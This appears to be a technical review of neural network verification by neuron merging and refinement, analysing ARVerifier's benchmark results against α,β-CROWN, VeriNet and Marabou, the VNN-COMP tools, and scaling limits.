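*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* reports a more demanding test because it combines ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN and VeriNet as well as Marabou. It uses the 186 queries from the ACAS Xu benchmark and 25 queries for each combination of MNIST network and pixel change, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The MNIST networks have two, four or six layers of 256 neurons. Cells again give queries solved and average seconds, except that the last row gives total seconds.

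| Queries | α,β-CROWN alone | with ARVerifier | VeriNet alone | with ARVerifier | Marabou alone | with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 / 7.9 | 186 / 9.5 | 186 / 6.2 | 186 / 10.8 | 180 / 147 | 183 / 126 |
| 2 layers, 0.02 | 25 / 0.4 | 25 / 2.2 | 25 / 0.2 | 25 / 3.2 | 25 / 35 | 25 / 59 |
| 2 layers, 0.05 | 25 / 0.3 | 25 / 3.3 | 25 / 1.5 | 25 / 5.7 | 20 / 720 | 25 / 523 |
| 4 layers, 0.02 | 25 / 1.3 | 25 / 5.4 | 24 / 76 | 25 / 50 | 22 / 279 | 23 / 241 |
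| 4 layers, 0.05 | 19 / 497 | 21 / 421 | 11 / 1,024 | 16 / 896 | 7 / 1,435 | 11 / 1,310 |
| 6 layers, 0.02 | 24 / 77 | 25 / 52 | 21 / 290 | 23 / 176 | 14 / 997 | 16 / 884 |
| 6 layers, 0.05 | 12 / 941 | 16 / 838 | 10 / 1,094 | 15 / 845 | 4 / 1,594 | 5 / 1,454 |
| All 336 | 316 / 39,399 | 323 / 34,826 | 302 / 63,279 | 315 / 51,445 | 272 / 153,893 | 288 / 135,125 |

ARVerifier reduced the total time by 11.61% with α,β-CROWN, 18.70% with VeriNet and 12.20% with Marabou. But it slowed down the two faster verifiers on ACAS Xu and on the smallest MNIST network, and it also slowed down α,β-CROWN on the four-layer network at the easier setting. The slowdown was only a few seconds per query, which is large relative to a one-second query but negligible for one that would take an hour.

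With α,β-CROWN, the total gain comes entirely from avoided timeouts. The next table separates timeouts from solved queries. It counts each unsolved query as 1,800 seconds, as the totals appear to.

| Verifier | Unsolved, alone | Unsolved, with ARVerifier | Seconds on solved queries, alone | Seconds on solved queries, with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 20 | 13 | 3,399 | 11,426 |
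| VeriNet | 34 | 21 | 2,079 | 13,645 |
| Marabou | 64 | 48 | 38,693 | 48,725 |

The time spent on solved queries rose for all three verifiers. Some of this increase is expected, because the newly solved queries are among the hardest. Even so, the percentages depend heavily on the time limit. If the limit had been an hour and none of the unsolved queries had finished in the extra time, the saving with α,β-CROWN would have been 22.8% instead of 11.6%, with no change in either tool. The number of additional queries solved is easier to interpret, at 7, 13 and 16 out of 336.

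For a VeriNet user, changing the verifier would have worked at least as well as adding reduction. ARVerifier raised the number of instances VeriNet solved from 302 to 315, while α,β-CROWN alone solved 316 and took 38% less time than VeriNet alone. α,β-CROWN had a GPU, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Combining α,β-CROWN with reduction solved the most instances, 323.

The older reduction tools did worse with VeriNet. NARv solved 306 queries in 65,152 seconds, four more than VeriNet alone but in slightly more total time. The 2020 tool solved 301 queries, one fewer than VeriNet alone, and took 96,826 seconds, which is 53% longer. A reduction tool that is faster than an earlier one may therefore still be slower than using no reduction. Liu and colleagues report that NARv was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2020 tool on ACAS Xu, but that comparison has no results for Marabou alone.

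The published gains over NARv and the 2020 tool, 26.64% and 46.87%, use different bases. ARVerifier took 51,445 seconds. The first figure is the time saved over NARv as a percentage of ARVerifier's own time, while the second is the time saved over the 2020 tool as a percentage of that tool's time. If both savings are measured against the older tool's time, they are 21.0% and 46.9%.

### Speed-ups from networks that hardly shrink

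ARVerifier's gains are surprising given the size of its abstract networks. This table compares the number of hidden neurons in the original networks with the average number after the initial merging, before refinement.

| Network, pixel change | Original | ARVerifier | NARv | 2020 tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 267 | 274 | 986 |
| 2 layers, 0.02 | 512 | 560 | 533 | 1,834 |
| 2 layers, 0.05 | 512 | 490 | 463 | 1,743 |
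| 4 layers, 0.02 | 1,024 | 998 | 1,132 | 2,453 |
| 4 layers, 0.05 | 1,024 | 987 | 965 | 2,489 |
| 6 layers, 0.02 | 1,536 | 1,484 | 1,684 | 4,962 |
| 6 layers, 0.05 | 1,536 | 1,473 | 1,379 | 4,627 |

For a four-layer network and a pixel change of 0.05, ARVerifier raised the number of queries VeriNet settled from 11 to 16, using networks that started only 3.6% smaller than the original. Refinement can only add neurons, so the networks that settled the queries may have been larger than the starting ones. The 2020 safety results also show faster verdicts on larger networks.

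One possible explanation is that merging removes more unstable neurons than the total suggests. If one of the inc neurons in a merge is active throughout the region, the merged neuron is too, even if the others were unstable. In the running example, let x1 lie between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. Then v2 is always active, while v1 and v3 are unstable. Merging v1 with v2 gives

2·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) + v3

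The merged neuron is always active, so only v3 may need a case split. Merging has reduced the number of neurons from three to two and the number of unstable neurons from two to one. The reduced network's maximum output is 10, which is still low enough to prove y ≤ 10.

Merging can also have the opposite effect and create unstable neurons. For x between 0 and 1, the inc neurons ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(−x − 0.5) are always inactive, but they merge into ReLU(x − 0.5), which is unstable. Splitting neurons into inc and dec copies also adds unstable neurons, unless the verifier recognises that two copies have the same state. The published tables don't give the number of unstable neurons, so they can't show which effect was stronger.

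A benchmark in the verification competition shows how little the size and the function of a network determine its difficulty. ReluSplitter, described by Ladner and colleagues, takes an existing query and builds an equivalent network on which the same property is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose value z always lies between 1 and 3. It equals

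2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which contains two unstable neurons and computes exactly the same value.

Attacks could also explain part of the gain. ARVerifier attacks the original network before merging, and the counts of solved queries include counterexamples (the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, but only 139 of the properties hold). If the attack found some of the additional MNIST verdicts, merging did not contribute to them. The results don't report counterexamples and proofs separately.

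Chance is a weaker explanation. Each row has only 25 MNIST queries, but ARVerifier solved more queries than the plain verifier in 13 of the main table's 21 comparisons and the same number in the other eight. The comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same queries, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

However, ARVerifier may help in the same way that any different verifier would. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. In the 2022 competition's category for fully connected networks, for example, nnenum solved many queries that PeregriNN missed, and PeregriNN solved many that nnenum missed. Merging neurons changes the verifier's search, which may then succeed where the search on the original network got stuck. A fair test would list the queries that reduction solves but no plain verifier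 does. It would also include the split but unmerged network as a control, and report proofs and counterexamples separately.

### What competition tools use

None of the tool descriptions from the last two competitions mentions merging neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and thirteen took part in 2026. Marabou, VeriNet and Planet, which most of the merging experiments use, were absent in both years. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound, a search that splits a query into cases and drops each case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

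CORA is the clearest example, because it already implements Ladner and Althoff's buckets. It came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. In both years its team described zonotopes, splitting and refinement of the input set, but not the removal of neurons. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is another example. Its developers combined many known techniques, including zonotopes, integer programming and branch and bound, but their description doesn't mention merging.

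This is weak evidence against merging. The descriptions are short, a tool may simplify the network without mentioning it, and nobody has shown that a merging tool would have done badly. The rules also make reduction less attractive than it might be elsewhere:

- Time limits are short. They are 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and 20 seconds for a benchmark on sentence classification, compared with up to 20 hours in the merging experiments.
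- Speed within the limit earns nothing, so reduction helps only if it turns an unsolved query into a solved one.
- A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. A single false proof from a faulty merge would cancel 15 correct answers.

The competition shows that the baseline has changed. In 2020, Marabou without reduction solved 35 of 90 ACAS Xu safety queries, given up to 20 hours for each. In the ARVerifier experiments, α,β-CROWN averaged 7.9 seconds on 186 queries based on the same list of properties. A large speed-up over the 2020 result therefore no longer shows that reduction is useful, and ACAS Xu is now too easy for reduction to save much time.

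### How large the networks are

The largest network in these comparisons is the six-layer MNIST classifier, which has 1,536 hidden neurons and about 530,000 weights and biases. The largest in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million, about 260 times as many. The gap in difficulty is smaller than that ratio, since some of the VGG16 queries change only one pixel, but merging has to process the whole network before verification starts.

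Methods that remove neurons have handled larger networks than this. Ostrovsky and colleagues freed neurons in convolutional networks with up to 4,636 neurons, and Zhong and colleagues removed stable neurons from a classifier with 286,820 neurons. Neither method has to compare pairs of neurons.

For the max/min rule, that comparison becomes slow in wide layers. A layer with 10,000 neurons, each split into an inc and a dec copy, has about 100 million pairs with matching labels. If the previous layer has the same width, comparing the incoming weights takes about 2 trillion subtractions. A tool can sample the pairs or save earlier results, but choosing what to merge is no longer the negligible step it was for ACAS Xu.

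Convolutional layers add a storage problem. The first layer of VGG16 applies the same 1,728 weights throughout the image to compute about 3.2 million neurons. Merging neurons at different positions gives them individual weights, so a tool can no longer store the layer this compactly. Storing each neuron's weights separately would take about 87 million numbers and prevent the verifier from using fast convolution routines on a GPU. Liu and colleagues note that a convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but for a network of this size the rewriting could take more time or memory than merging saves.

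### Signs that reduction is worth trying

The main sign that the reduction could save time is that a current verifier fails to settle a query within minutes and attacks on the original network find no counterexample. Such queries are a minority. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, where α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (about 5%) with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The rate depended strongly on the network. For CIFAR-10 with a pixel change of 2/255, widening the same architecture raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. With a change of 8/255, the numbers were almost the same (134 for the original width and 132 for the wider version). The wide network at 2/255 would be a good test of whether merging can remove the extra difficulty.

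A few quick checks can then show whether a particular reduction is promising:

- **Unstable neurons.** Compute bounds for both networks and count the unstable neurons in each. If A has as many as N, it is unlikely to be easier to verify, even if it has fewer neurons.
- **Output at difficult inputs.** If A exceeds the threshold at a point from an attack on N, the first query is certain to fail.
- **Reuse.** The time to build A matters less if several queries can share it.
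- **The verifier's bottleneck.** Removing only stable neurons helps little if the verifier spends most of its time on case splits.

For a large set of queries, measuring the benefit on a sample is safer than relying on published percentages. One can run 20 or 30 of the unsolved queries with and without reduction, using the same verifier and time limit, and count the additional verdicts reduction gives. The two versions often solve different queries, so if there is enough hardware, running both in parallel may be better than choosing one. With only one machine, it makes sense to start with the plain verifier, switch to reduction after a few minutes, and return to the original network if the first few refinements don't lead to a proof.
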